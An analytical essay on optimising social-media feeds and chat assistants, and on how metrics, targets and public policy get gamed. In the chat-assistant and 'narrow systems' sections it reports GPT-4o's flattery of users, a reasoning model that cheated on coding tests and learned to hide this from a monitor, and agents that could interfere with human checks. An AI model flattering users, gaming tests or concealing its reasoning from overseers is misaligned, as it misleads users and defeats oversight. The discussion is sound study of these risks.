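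- More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so the machine can't keep raising one attribute without lowering another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low. In the table the attributes stop at zero, so the loss is limited.
- The objective never changes, and the machine pursues it to the end.

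Real feeds fit some of these assumptions better than others. Attention is limited, but a platform can still have room to improve one thing without giving up another. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, for example, feeds got better and activity didn't fall. Companies also sometimes change their objectives. The theorem also doesn't specify how soon a collapse would happen. The experiments on feeds have found small effects rather than a collapse, but most of those experiments lasted only weeks or months.

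Adding a well-being metric to a feed's objective may not fix the feed. The longer objective will probably still omit something people value, and if it does, the theorem still applies. In the model, a machine that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged is safe, because any gain in its objective is then a real gain. Nobody knows how to enforce this for a long and partly unknown list of attributes, although capping known harms would partly do so. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper with others that propose limiting how powerfully a system optimises. For a platform, that might mean no longer searching for gains of 0.2 per cent.

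### Systems that change their users

All these failures can occur even if users' wishes never change. But *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting users better or because users become easier to predict. Users can become easier to predict because individuals' interests change or because the less predictable users leave.

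Engineers can guard against this by training the system to maximise only the chance of the next click, so that it gains nothing from giving up clicks now to get more later. Krueger and colleagues built small tests to see when this protection fails. In one, a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. A learner that maximises only its score in the present round should never cooperate. The equivalent in a feed would be showing someone a slightly less clickable post today because it will make them easier to please tomorrow.

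Ordinary short-sighted learners almost never cooperated. When Krueger and colleagues trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best, the learners often cooperated. A platform's outer loop selects among versions of a feed in a similar way, so it could favour a version that changes its users even if the ranking model only predicts the next click. This is an analogy, though, and the researchers didn't test it on a platform.

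The researchers simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made readers more interested in similar ones, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. With the extra layer of selection, the recommender became accurate sooner, readers' interests changed faster and further, and the audience narrowed more quickly, typically to a single type of reader. One remedy, moving learners between environments so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had caused, worked in the small tests but not in this simulation. The researchers had built the simulation so that readers would change, and it showed that a different training method can increase that change, even with the same objective.

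Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders trained to maximise engagement over a long period. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta have both worked on recommenders of this kind. In the simulation, users' preferences could drift, and people with certain preferences were more predictable and so easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by how much users enjoyed its choices at the time. They then asked how much users would have enjoyed the same choices with the preferences they started with, or with those they would have developed from a random feed:

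| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Same, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting people's preferences towards ones that were easy to satisfy. The penalty prevented most of this shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or nearly 30 per cent.

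A real company can't observe preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly. But for an unpenalised recommender trained on simulated users, it estimated a combined score of 7.17, more than twice the true score of 3.36. For the penalised version, the estimate was almost exactly right. In this case, at least, the monitoring tool's overestimate was largest for the system it was meant to detect.

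Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing people, and wrote that the extent of such influence in practice had "yet to be measured". Measuring it would require a baseline, because people's tastes change anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the speed and total amount of change relative to what would have happened under a reference system. Someone has to choose that system, and even a random feed is not neutral. The limit also should not stop people from changing their minds because of a good argument.

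### Evidence from working platforms

Researchers have since found that deployed feeds change people. In an experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, for example, the algorithm changed users' opinions and whom they followed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on the opposite effect, in which users changed a recommender. A platform ran a temporary moderation campaign to promote social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, and the evidence suggests that the recommender learned from this behaviour. After the campaign ended, users' feeds and engagement remained different, and the platform had unintentionally become more engaging.

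These experiments show that feeds and users can change each other, but neither shows a recommender changing people *because* this makes them easier to predict. To test that, a company could give one group a ranking trained for the next click and another group one trained for long-term engagement. After a year, it could check whether the second group's interests had narrowed and their clicks had become more predictable. The harm to users may be the same whatever the cause, but engineers need to know the cause because removing an incentive helps only if it was responsible.

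### Models of the whole loop

Short experiments miss how creators adapt to a ranking, so some researchers simulate users, creators and the recommender together. Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, assume that users are most satisfied by posts close to their own opinions, that friends influence each other and that creators move towards their audiences. In this model, a recommender that always maximises satisfaction sorts creators into clusters of similar opinion. Their alternative recommender also considers each user's social network. As it takes more of the network into account, fewer clusters form, but users are less satisfied.

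Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, ask whether an objective that mixes engagement with penalties has a sensible solution at all. Their recommender chooses which opinion to show each user. It earns reward when that opinion agrees with the user's own, and pays penalties for polarisation, for moving people away from the opinions they would otherwise have held, for showing opinions far from the user's own and for heavy exposure. If every user and topic has the same weights, the following condition is enough to rule out the problems they study in the basic version of the model:

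*p* + *d* + *c* > (*e* + 2*c*)² / (4(*x* + *c*))

Here *e* is the weight on engagement, and *p*, *d*, *c* and *x* are the weights on the four penalties in the order above. If *c* and *x* are both 1, then to meet the condition *p* and *d* must add up to more than 1 when *e* is 2, and more than 3.5 when *e* is 4. Doubling the weight on engagement therefore makes the minimum total for these two penalties 3.5 times as large. If the penalties are too weak, opinions can move towards extremes without settling. In other cases no best recommendation exists, because each one can be slightly improved. The company can then no longer trade a little engagement for a little less polarisation by adjusting the weights.

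Both models are theoretical, and both equate engagement with agreement, although people also comment on posts that infuriate them. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a toy society in which engagement comes from dissatisfaction. People in a network either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Someone cheated by a contact may ask the recommender for a new one, and these requests count as engagement. Always recommending cheats produced the most requests, and always recommending cooperators the fewest. A dating app that earns money only while its users are single has a similar incentive to recommend bad matches. In the simulation, recommenders trained for engagement generally left the society worse off than those trained to promote cooperation.

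### Chat assistants

Developers of chat assistants, like developers of systems that rank posts, need a number to train on, and users' approval is an obvious choice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

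OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Managers relied on the good results and released the update, a decision the company later called wrong. The episode supports the cautious version of Stray's fifth premise, that numbers are necessary but not sufficient, because a few people noticed the problem by talking to the model.

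Surveying users might not reveal the harm done by flattering AI models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments, participants who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see exposed a flaw that engagement figures had hidden. With flattery, however, users' stated opinions and their behaviour both favour the harmful product. Part of the harm also falls on the other person in the conflict, who would not be included in a survey of users.

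OpenAI has begun to publish figures on distress among ChatGPT users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that in a given week 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

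Figures like these estimate how many people might need help, but they don't measure ChatGPT's effect on them. Some people will have turned to it because they were already in distress, and using it may have made others worse. To separate the two, OpenAI would need a comparison, for example between users who were randomly given different versions of the model. Rare signals are also hard to count. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.1 per cent, two thirds of the published figure for suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably.

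### Whether narrow systems are easier to align

Stray's claim that narrow systems are easier to align depends on people watching the effects and changing the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests when this should work. In one version, the designer checks the state of the world at regular intervals and can replace the objective or switch the machine off. Improvement is guaranteed, up to a point, if the objective always contains the attributes where a small gain currently matters most, the machine doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer checks.

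In the feed with four attributes, staff who checked every month would see the overall value fall in the fifth month and could switch the objective to diversity and well-being. Staff who checked after six months would find an overall value of 16, the same as at the start, and might conclude that the system had no effect.

The designer in the model sees all four attributes at every check, including those that the objective omits. The model is a good theoretical argument for Stray's weak claim, since staff can use a measure that is too slow or expensive for an objective function to decide when to change that function. But it assumes away the hardest part of monitoring a real platform, which is observing those attributes.

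Stray's claim holds best for harms that are quick, obvious and reversible. GPT-4o's flattery was so blatant that users shared examples within days, and OpenAI could go back to the previous version. People might have mistaken milder flattery for friendliness and never complained.

Slow effects are harder to correct because an early check can show an effect in the wrong direction, as it did in Facebook's two-year test of removing quality rules. Some effects also outlast the setting that caused them. On X, users still followed the accounts they had added under the algorithm after it was switched off. And if a feed changes what people want, they may sincerely report that they are satisfied with it, so the company's surveys would not reveal the problem.

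Stray compared narrow systems with a general intelligence that didn't exist. Developers have since built AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision. These agents can do much more between human checks than a ranking model, which only orders posts. This makes it harder to meet the condition that the machine should change the world only slightly between checks, unless people check more often or restrict what the agent can do.

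An agent may also be able to interfere with the check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution depends on the machine not hindering people from changing its objective. A feed's ranking model has no obvious way to hinder them, and managers are more likely to resist a new objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models that could not manipulate the score they were trained on, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

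*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught much of the cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. But when the researchers made this monitoring part of the training objective, penalising reasoning that looked like cheating, and applied enough of this pressure, the first model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. A platform that trains its ranking on users' survey answers runs a milder version of the same risk. To find out whether the feed has improved, it needs another measure that is used in neither the ranking nor the team's targets.

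## The problems they share with public policy

Governments managed people by numbers long before companies ranked feeds. Stray conceded that steering a platform brings the problems of public policy with it. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have described many of these problems, and some have measured them in hospitals and cities, where the records are often better than any that platforms have released.

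### Targets and gaming

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will feel to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it tracks. This is now called Campbell's law. The claim about distorting the activity goes further than Goodhart's law, which concerns only the measure. For example, some American police departments came under pressure over the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it, which corrupted the statistic. They also distorted the justice system by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to old, unsolved burglaries, so a burglar who confessed to more crimes could spend less time in prison.

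England used targets on a much larger scale in its National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that provides most of the country's health care. From 2001, the government gave each NHS organisation an annual star rating based on about 50 targets and published the results. Managers whose hospitals did badly could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called the system "targets and terror". They reported both large improvements and evidence that staff had manipulated the figures:

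| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming or error |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency departments: no patient to spend more than four hours there | The share who did fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004 | Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time |
| Ambulances: reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst services went from about 40 per cent in 1999–2000 to nearly 70 per cent in 2002–03 | A third of services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
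| Planned treatment: nobody to wait more than 12 months by March 2003 | Almost nobody in England did, compared with 10 per cent of patients on Scottish lists | Spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three |

Patients may misremember, but their accounts suggest that waits in emergency departments did get shorter, though by less than hospitals reported. In 2002–03, 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours there, and two years later 77 per cent said so. The official figure for the later year was 96 per cent.

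In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. The hospital's own incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) tested the effect of England's waiting-time targets by comparing England with Scotland, which didn't adopt them. Relative to Scotland, the average wait for planned treatment fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days. English hospitals also admitted 11 per cent more planned patients. Death rates after emergency admissions didn't rise, and death rates among heart-attack patients fell.

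Most of the 55-day difference arose because waits got longer in Scotland. After allowing for a trend common to both countries, long waits grew by about 48 days in Scotland and shrank by about 7 in England. The result therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have grown as Scottish ones did. Propper and colleagues think this is likely because Wales and Northern Ireland had similar trends.

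They also found manipulation. Hospitals at greater risk of missing the target suspended more patients from their waiting lists and removed more altogether. Propper and colleagues concluded that this was probably either better management of the lists or too rare to affect patients' health overall. But they acknowledged that their measures covered only patients treated in hospital, and that some of those removed from the lists may never have been. Death rates also wouldn't show that people had gone blind.

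Gaming and improvement can therefore coexist. A minister who knew only about the altered records might have scrapped a policy that got many people treated sooner, while the shorter waits alone would have made the policy look better than it was. Propper and colleagues suggest that the targets worked partly because almost everyone agreed that long waits were a problem, so staff may have treated the targets as a shared mission. A platform could probably expect similar agreement about reducing threats, but not about reducing polarisation.

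Two other kinds of gaming, which Bevan and Hood trace to Soviet factories, depend on how managers set a target. If this year's output determines next year's target, a sensible factory director will exceed the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. And if a target is a fixed threshold, nobody has a reason to do better than it requires. A platform's cap on harm has the second weakness. A team whose feed contains 4 per cent hostile posts under a cap of 6 per cent can let that share rise by 2 percentage points to gain engagement. A fixed penalty for each hostile post avoids this weakness.

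Figures are easier to manipulate when the people judged by them also report them. Chinese local governments used to report their own progress towards the central government's pollution targets (VoxDev, *Technology as a tool for governance*, 2020). The central government then introduced automatic monitors, on different dates in different cities. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and just after each change. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The air itself was unlikely to get a third dirtier whenever a city switched, so the earlier reports must have been too low. They had left out about a quarter of the pollution (35 of every 135 units).

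Greenstone and colleagues report that the under-reporting was greater in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after monitoring was automated, which suggests that the false figures had led people to protect themselves too little. The new monitors made the figures more accurate, but this did not in itself make the air cleaner.

Campbell thought researchers should evaluate policies but refuse to evaluate the people who run them, because officials whose careers are at stake can sabotage the evaluation. This advice conflicts with Stray's third step, which turns the well-being proxy into a performance measure for the team. Yet a target with no consequences may achieve little. The ambulance target had existed since 1996, but performance jumped only after the government made it a key part of the star ratings. A company that follows Stray's third step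 should therefore expect its team to try harder to meet the target, but also to game it.

### How people adapt to a new rule

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have consequences that nobody anticipated. *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy" of interests among the causes he identified. Merton used the last phrase for cases where people want a result so badly that they don't consider what else their action will do. That explanation fits Facebook's emoji weights better than ignorance does, because the company wanted more interaction and adopted the weights despite a staff member's warning.

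Merton also included public predictions. If a radio station forecasts heavy traffic on the coast road, drivers may avoid the road and make the forecast wrong. When X revealed that it gives a weight of 20 to the chance that someone will copy a post's link, writers gained a reason to ask readers to copy links. If enough readers do, copying a link will no longer show the interest it did when staff chose the weight.

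The economist Robert Lucas applied similar reasoning to forecasting in 1976. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is that a relationship estimated under one policy can fail under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. For example, economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended partly on inflation being unexpected. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and unemployment may not fall.

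Suppose a platform's records show that posts with ten more comments score one point higher for reader satisfaction. Staff give comments more weight, expecting 20 more per post and so two more points of satisfaction. Writers start ending posts with "agree or disagree?", and comments rise by 30 per post. If only five of the extra comments reflect greater interest, and the rest add nothing for readers, satisfaction rises by half a point. The staff had estimated the old relationship correctly, but it held only because writers had no special reason to ask for comments.

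Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on people's aims, which are less likely to change with the policy. A platform's staff could consider what a publisher who wants readers, or a party that wants votes, would do under the new formula. They could also ask a few publishers and parties before the launch. More than a year after Facebook introduced its 2018 formula, the company's researchers reported what European parties had learned from it, but the parties had already changed their campaigns by then.

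Users adapt as well. Campbell expected local political organisations to campaign for particular survey answers, as they campaign for votes, once surveys influenced government decisions. If a platform demotes posts that users call bad for the world, activists have a reason to say this about anything their opponents write. A survey of a small random sample is fairly hard to influence this way, but blocking and reporting are easier to organise because any user can do them at any time.

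A tax rule usually stays the same while people adjust to it, but a feed's ranking model retrains on writers' behaviour as they adapt to it. A relationship that staff estimated last month may therefore soon be out of date, even if nobody has deliberately changed the formula.

### Piecemeal and utopian engineering

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper opposed utopian social engineering, which tries to rebuild a whole society to match a blueprint of an ideal one. He favoured piecemeal engineering, in which planners pick a serious existing evil, such as unemployment or unsafe factories, try a limited reform and check whether it helped. His main reason was that planners know too little to foresee all the effects of rebuilding a society, and if everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. He also thought that utopian governments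 tend to suppress criticism, because their plans take decades and complaints get in the way. As The Ideas Letter notes, he was worried about the state, not private companies.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described how governments simplify what they want to control. His best-known example is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Officials who wanted a steady income from timber recorded a forest as a quantity of wood, and foresters then made the real forest more like this record by replacing mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species. The first plantings grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also lost plants, firewood and grazing that officials had never recorded.

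Scott thought that simplification was a normal and often useful part of government. It led to disaster when planners had too much faith in their own designs, a state had the power to impose them, and the people affected were too weak to resist. He also emphasised the practical knowledge that people gain from living and working in one place, which central plans tend to ignore.

A feed also simplifies, although it records far more about each person than any nineteenth-century state could. It has to reduce everyone's experience to recorded behaviour and then to a score, even though it doesn't need everyone to be alike. The moderator of a group for bereaved parents may know that a member who reads every night and never writes gets more from the group than anyone else. A formula that rewards comments will give that member's reading almost no value. If the moderator starts posting provocative questions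 to keep the group visible, the group will change to fit the formula, as the forest changed to fit the records.

Popper's distinction doesn't neatly fit a company that makes hundreds of small, tested changes. Its method resembles piecemeal engineering because each change is limited and staff can undo it. But a piecemeal engineer chooses each reform to relieve a particular evil and judges it by whether it does so. YouTube's staff judged about 150 changes in one year mainly by whether they increased viewing time. The company pursued a single overriding goal, but it had no blueprint for society and didn't have to decide what life should be like once it reached the goal.

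If half of the extra viewing from those 150 changes had come out of people's sleep, someone who began by watching for an hour a day would have lost about ten minutes of sleep a night in total. Each change would have accounted for only about four seconds, which no survey could detect. A company can therefore test every change carefully and still not know their combined effect on people. To measure that effect, it needs a holdout group that received none of the changes.

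Replacing viewing time with a well-being metric would give a platform a better goal, but the platform would still be optimising a single number. Popper thought governments should concentrate on reducing avoidable suffering and leave people to pursue happiness in their own ways, partly because people agree more readily about suffering than about happiness. On this view, a platform that tries to reduce unwanted messages to teenagers is doing piecemeal engineering, while one that tries to maximise its users' life satisfaction is closer to utopian engineering. This is a reason to prefer Stray's weak claim and a few limited targets to the strong claim.

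### Why effects shrink

Social programmes often achieve less than their supporters promise. In *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*, the sociologist Rossi (1987) put this as an "iron law": before anyone evaluates a large social programme, the best estimate of its net effect is zero. His "stainless steel law" added that the better researchers design an evaluation, the more likely it is to find no effect. Rossi didn't mean these laws to be taken literally. The Center for Global Development quotes his description of them as a "slightly overdrawn view" of two decades of evaluations, and he later said that the iron law had caused him considerable embarrassment because people so often misused it. According to *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, his underlying worry was that governments knew too little about social problems to design programmes that would work.

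Facebook's attempt to increase meaningful interactions made no detectable difference to users' general well-being, which fits the iron law well. The next attempt could still succeed. The iron law is most useful as a starting assumption that good evidence can overturn.

Stronger evidence comes from government trials of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. A nudge doesn't forbid anything or significantly change financial incentives. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the results of every trial run by two large American teams that test nudges for government agencies. They compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. Nudges increased the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the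 government trials.

They attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. In an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported how much the typical trials differed in size, and a short calculation shows why this matters:

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect (percentage points) | 8.7 | 1.4 |
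| Median number of people who received a given nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect that a trial had an 80 per cent chance of detecting (percentage points) | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Smallest estimate that would then be statistically significant (percentage points) | 4.4 | 0.6 |

An estimate is significant if it is at least 70 per cent as large as the effect in the row above. Suppose every nudge had an effect of 1.4 points. The typical journal trial would then find a significant benefit only if chance raised its estimate to at least 4.4 points, more than three times the true effect. If researchers publish only those trials, the average effect in the journals will be far too high, even if every published trial is reported honestly. DellaVigna and Linos estimated in the draft that only about one in ten trials without a significant result were published.

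A platform's internal archive of tests resembles the nudge units' records, since its samples are huge and it can keep the failures as well as the successes. The public evidence about platforms is more like the academic journals, because companies publicise changes that worked and leakers tend to pass on documents that show serious harm. Each kind of evidence probably exaggerates in its own direction. The nudge units solved this problem by handing over the records of all their trials, including the 87 per cent that had not been written up as academic papers. A platform could do the same for its tests of well-being without publishing its code.

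People who worked on government nudges also had a better idea of what to expect. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 points, but among those who worked on nudges it was 1.95, closer to the actual 1.4. Experienced product staff might similarly estimate the effect of a new ranking better than either its advocates or its critics. An effect of 1.4 points can still be worth having, since it increased take-up by 8 per cent at almost no cost per person. A slightly better ranking can also be worth having, as long as nobody has to give up much to get it.

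### What a government doesn't share with a platform

Campbell wanted governments to treat reforms as experiments, an idea he developed in a series of papers including Campbell (1991), *Methods for the Experimenting Society*. He complained that officials resisted assigning people at random, partly because it made them feel they were playing God and partly because a bad result would reflect on them. Platforms have largely overcome this resistance, which is their greatest advantage over governments. They run randomised tests all the time, usually without asking the people in them. But they designed most of these tests to find out what is good for the product, and would have to measure other outcomes as well to find out what is good for users.

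Platforms can also act much faster than governments. A government may need years to pass a law and more years to repeal it, whereas an engineer can restore an old weight in minutes. In practice, the decision often takes much longer than the engineering, as it did with Facebook's angry reactions. Restoring a weight also doesn't undo what people did in response to the change, such as following new accounts.

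Rapid changes are harder to adapt to. English hospitals knew in 2000 how the waiting-time targets would tighten over the next five years, and Propper and colleagues suggest that this notice encouraged them to reorganise instead of looking for quick fixes. A publisher that loses a third of its readers overnight has no time to reorganise, and its quickest fix is to write provocative headlines.

Health policy differs between England and Scotland, so researchers could compare the two. When a platform changes its ranking everywhere at once, researchers have no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Launching in some countries first would allow one, but the platform would still be setting rules for places it knows little about. Facebook chose its 2018 ranking formula in California, and political parties in Poland, Taiwan and India had to respond to it.

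Private ownership changes who bears the cost of a reform. If a calmer feed reduces viewing, the company loses advertising revenue, while much of the benefit goes to people who may not use the product. Ministers also have reasons to avoid bad news. Bevan and Hood found that nobody systematically audited the hospital figures, and suggest that a suspicious reader might think this was deliberate. On the other hand, people can leave a platform more easily than a country, so a company that treats its users badly enough may lose them to a competitor.

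England's system was still far more open than any platform's. The government published the targets and ratings, outside bodies surveyed patients and made spot checks, and a parliamentary committee reported on the patients who had lost their sight. Even so, evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance. The public learned about the effects of Facebook's formula from documents an employee had copied.

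Voters also had some say in the hospital targets. Shorter waits were one of the five pledges on which Tony Blair's Labour Party won the 1997 election. Another of his government's targets required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, and many practices met it by refusing to book appointments any further ahead. During the 2005 campaign, a voter asked Blair about this in public, and he apparently had no answer. Users of a feed can complain too, but they seldom know which target is causing the problem, and they can't vote out the managers who set it.

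## Who chooses the goal and who checks the result

Some feed users are furious when they learn what a company has been trying to change about them. In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether moods spread through friends' posts. The public learned about it in June 2014, when the researchers published the "emotional contagion" paper. Stray recalled this paper when he told worried readers that they were not alone.

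### The emotional contagion study

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. For one group of users, the feed left out some of their friends' positive posts each time it loaded. The chance of omitting any given post was between 10 and 90 per cent, depending on the user. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and each group had a control group whose feeds lost posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves:

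| Change to the feed | Positive words (percentage points) | Negative words (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest of these effects was about 0.02 SD. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, described it as one fewer emotional word per thousand. With roughly 155,000 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting effects half that size, so the change in people's writing was probably real. It's less clear whether their feelings changed. The software counted "not happy" as positive, and people whose friends all seem gloomy may hold back their own good news out of tact.

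The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Many readers thought this absurd, and the journal published a note of concern that the experiment may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. American rules on consent apply mainly to federally funded research, so they didn't cover a private company testing its own product. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results.

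Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused and explained that Facebook had wanted to know whether friends' cheerful posts made people feel left out. Stray wants companies to ask this sort of question. But Facebook's attempt to answer it caused a scandal, although its many tests to increase engagement had attracted little notice. Facebook responded by setting up an internal review for sensitive research, but another company might have decided it was safer not to publish.

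### Why people object to experiments

People often object to a comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy by itself. Meyer, Heck and colleagues found this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps that prevent infections. Some participants read that the director would print the steps on doctors' badges, others that the director would display them on posters, and others that the director would choose between the two at random for a trial and then keep whichever saved more lives. Participants disapproved of the experiment more than of either policy, although nobody in the scenario knew which policy was better.

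Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn interpret such reactions differently. In *Critical Condition*, they found that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it. This fits the Facebook case quite well, because few people would accept a policy of hiding their friends' good news even if Facebook had never called it an experiment. A test that compared an engagement-based feed with a calmer one would be easier to defend. If people objected to that test but accepted either feed, they would leave the company free to choose between the feeds without finding out which was better.

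Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to. In a 2015 study of 40 Facebook users by Eslami and colleagues, more than half didn't know that an algorithm filtered their feed. A company could tell users in general terms that it tests rankings, let them opt out, and have an independent board review any test that might harm people. Doing so would respect users more than relying on a clause in a data policy.

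Individual consent has limits that a better-worded consent form can't remove. If Anna agrees to try a feed that makes her calmer, what she posts may change too, and her friend Ben, who reads her posts, hasn't agreed to that. Asking everyone for explicit consent also makes a sample less representative. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge asked for it, and fewer than 4 per cent of those who began its screening questions ended up in its main sample. When a change affects a whole community, including people who never use the product, someone has to decide on the community's behalf, much as a council decides whether to close a road.

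### Whether a calmer feed is neutral

A feed that reduces hostility may benefit some people in a conflict more than others, even though the goal seems like one everyone could support. In 1966, a Gallup poll found that nearly two thirds of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of Martin Luther King. A ranking that promoted only what both sides approved of would have given his speeches little prominence. King had complained in his letter from Birmingham jail about moderates who preferred the absence of tension to the presence of justice.

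A rule can also affect one side more even when it treats every post alike. Suppose a governing party and its challenger each publish 1,000 posts a day. The challenger attacks the government in 200 of them, and the governing party attacks its opponents in 50. If a platform hides 90 per cent of hostile posts, the challenger loses 180 posts and the governing party loses 45. The challenger's share of visible posts falls from 50 to about 46 per cent. The hidden posts may include lies as well as the only mention of a minister's corruption.

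Such differences occur on real platforms. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. But the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Unequal suspension rates therefore don't prove that a platform is biased, but applying the same rules to everyone won't persuade the side that is suspended more often.

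In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), Stray accepts that conflict is part of democracy and argues that platforms should try to make it better rather than suppress it. That is a more defensible aim than a low polarisation score. A platform could demote threats while leaving angry criticism alone. But it would still be deciding where criticism becomes abuse, and each side would probably want that line in a different place.

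### Letting those affected choose

Engineers call a system "human-in-the-loop" when a person supervises it and can correct it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This works well when everyone agrees on what a good result is. Passengers and pilots both want the plane to land safely, but users of a feed may want opposite things. Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2018) proposes adding a social contract to human supervision. Society would have to decide which values give way when they conflict, and how to divide the benefits and burdens among groups. People would then need ways to express those decisions in terms engineers can use and to check whether the machine follows them.

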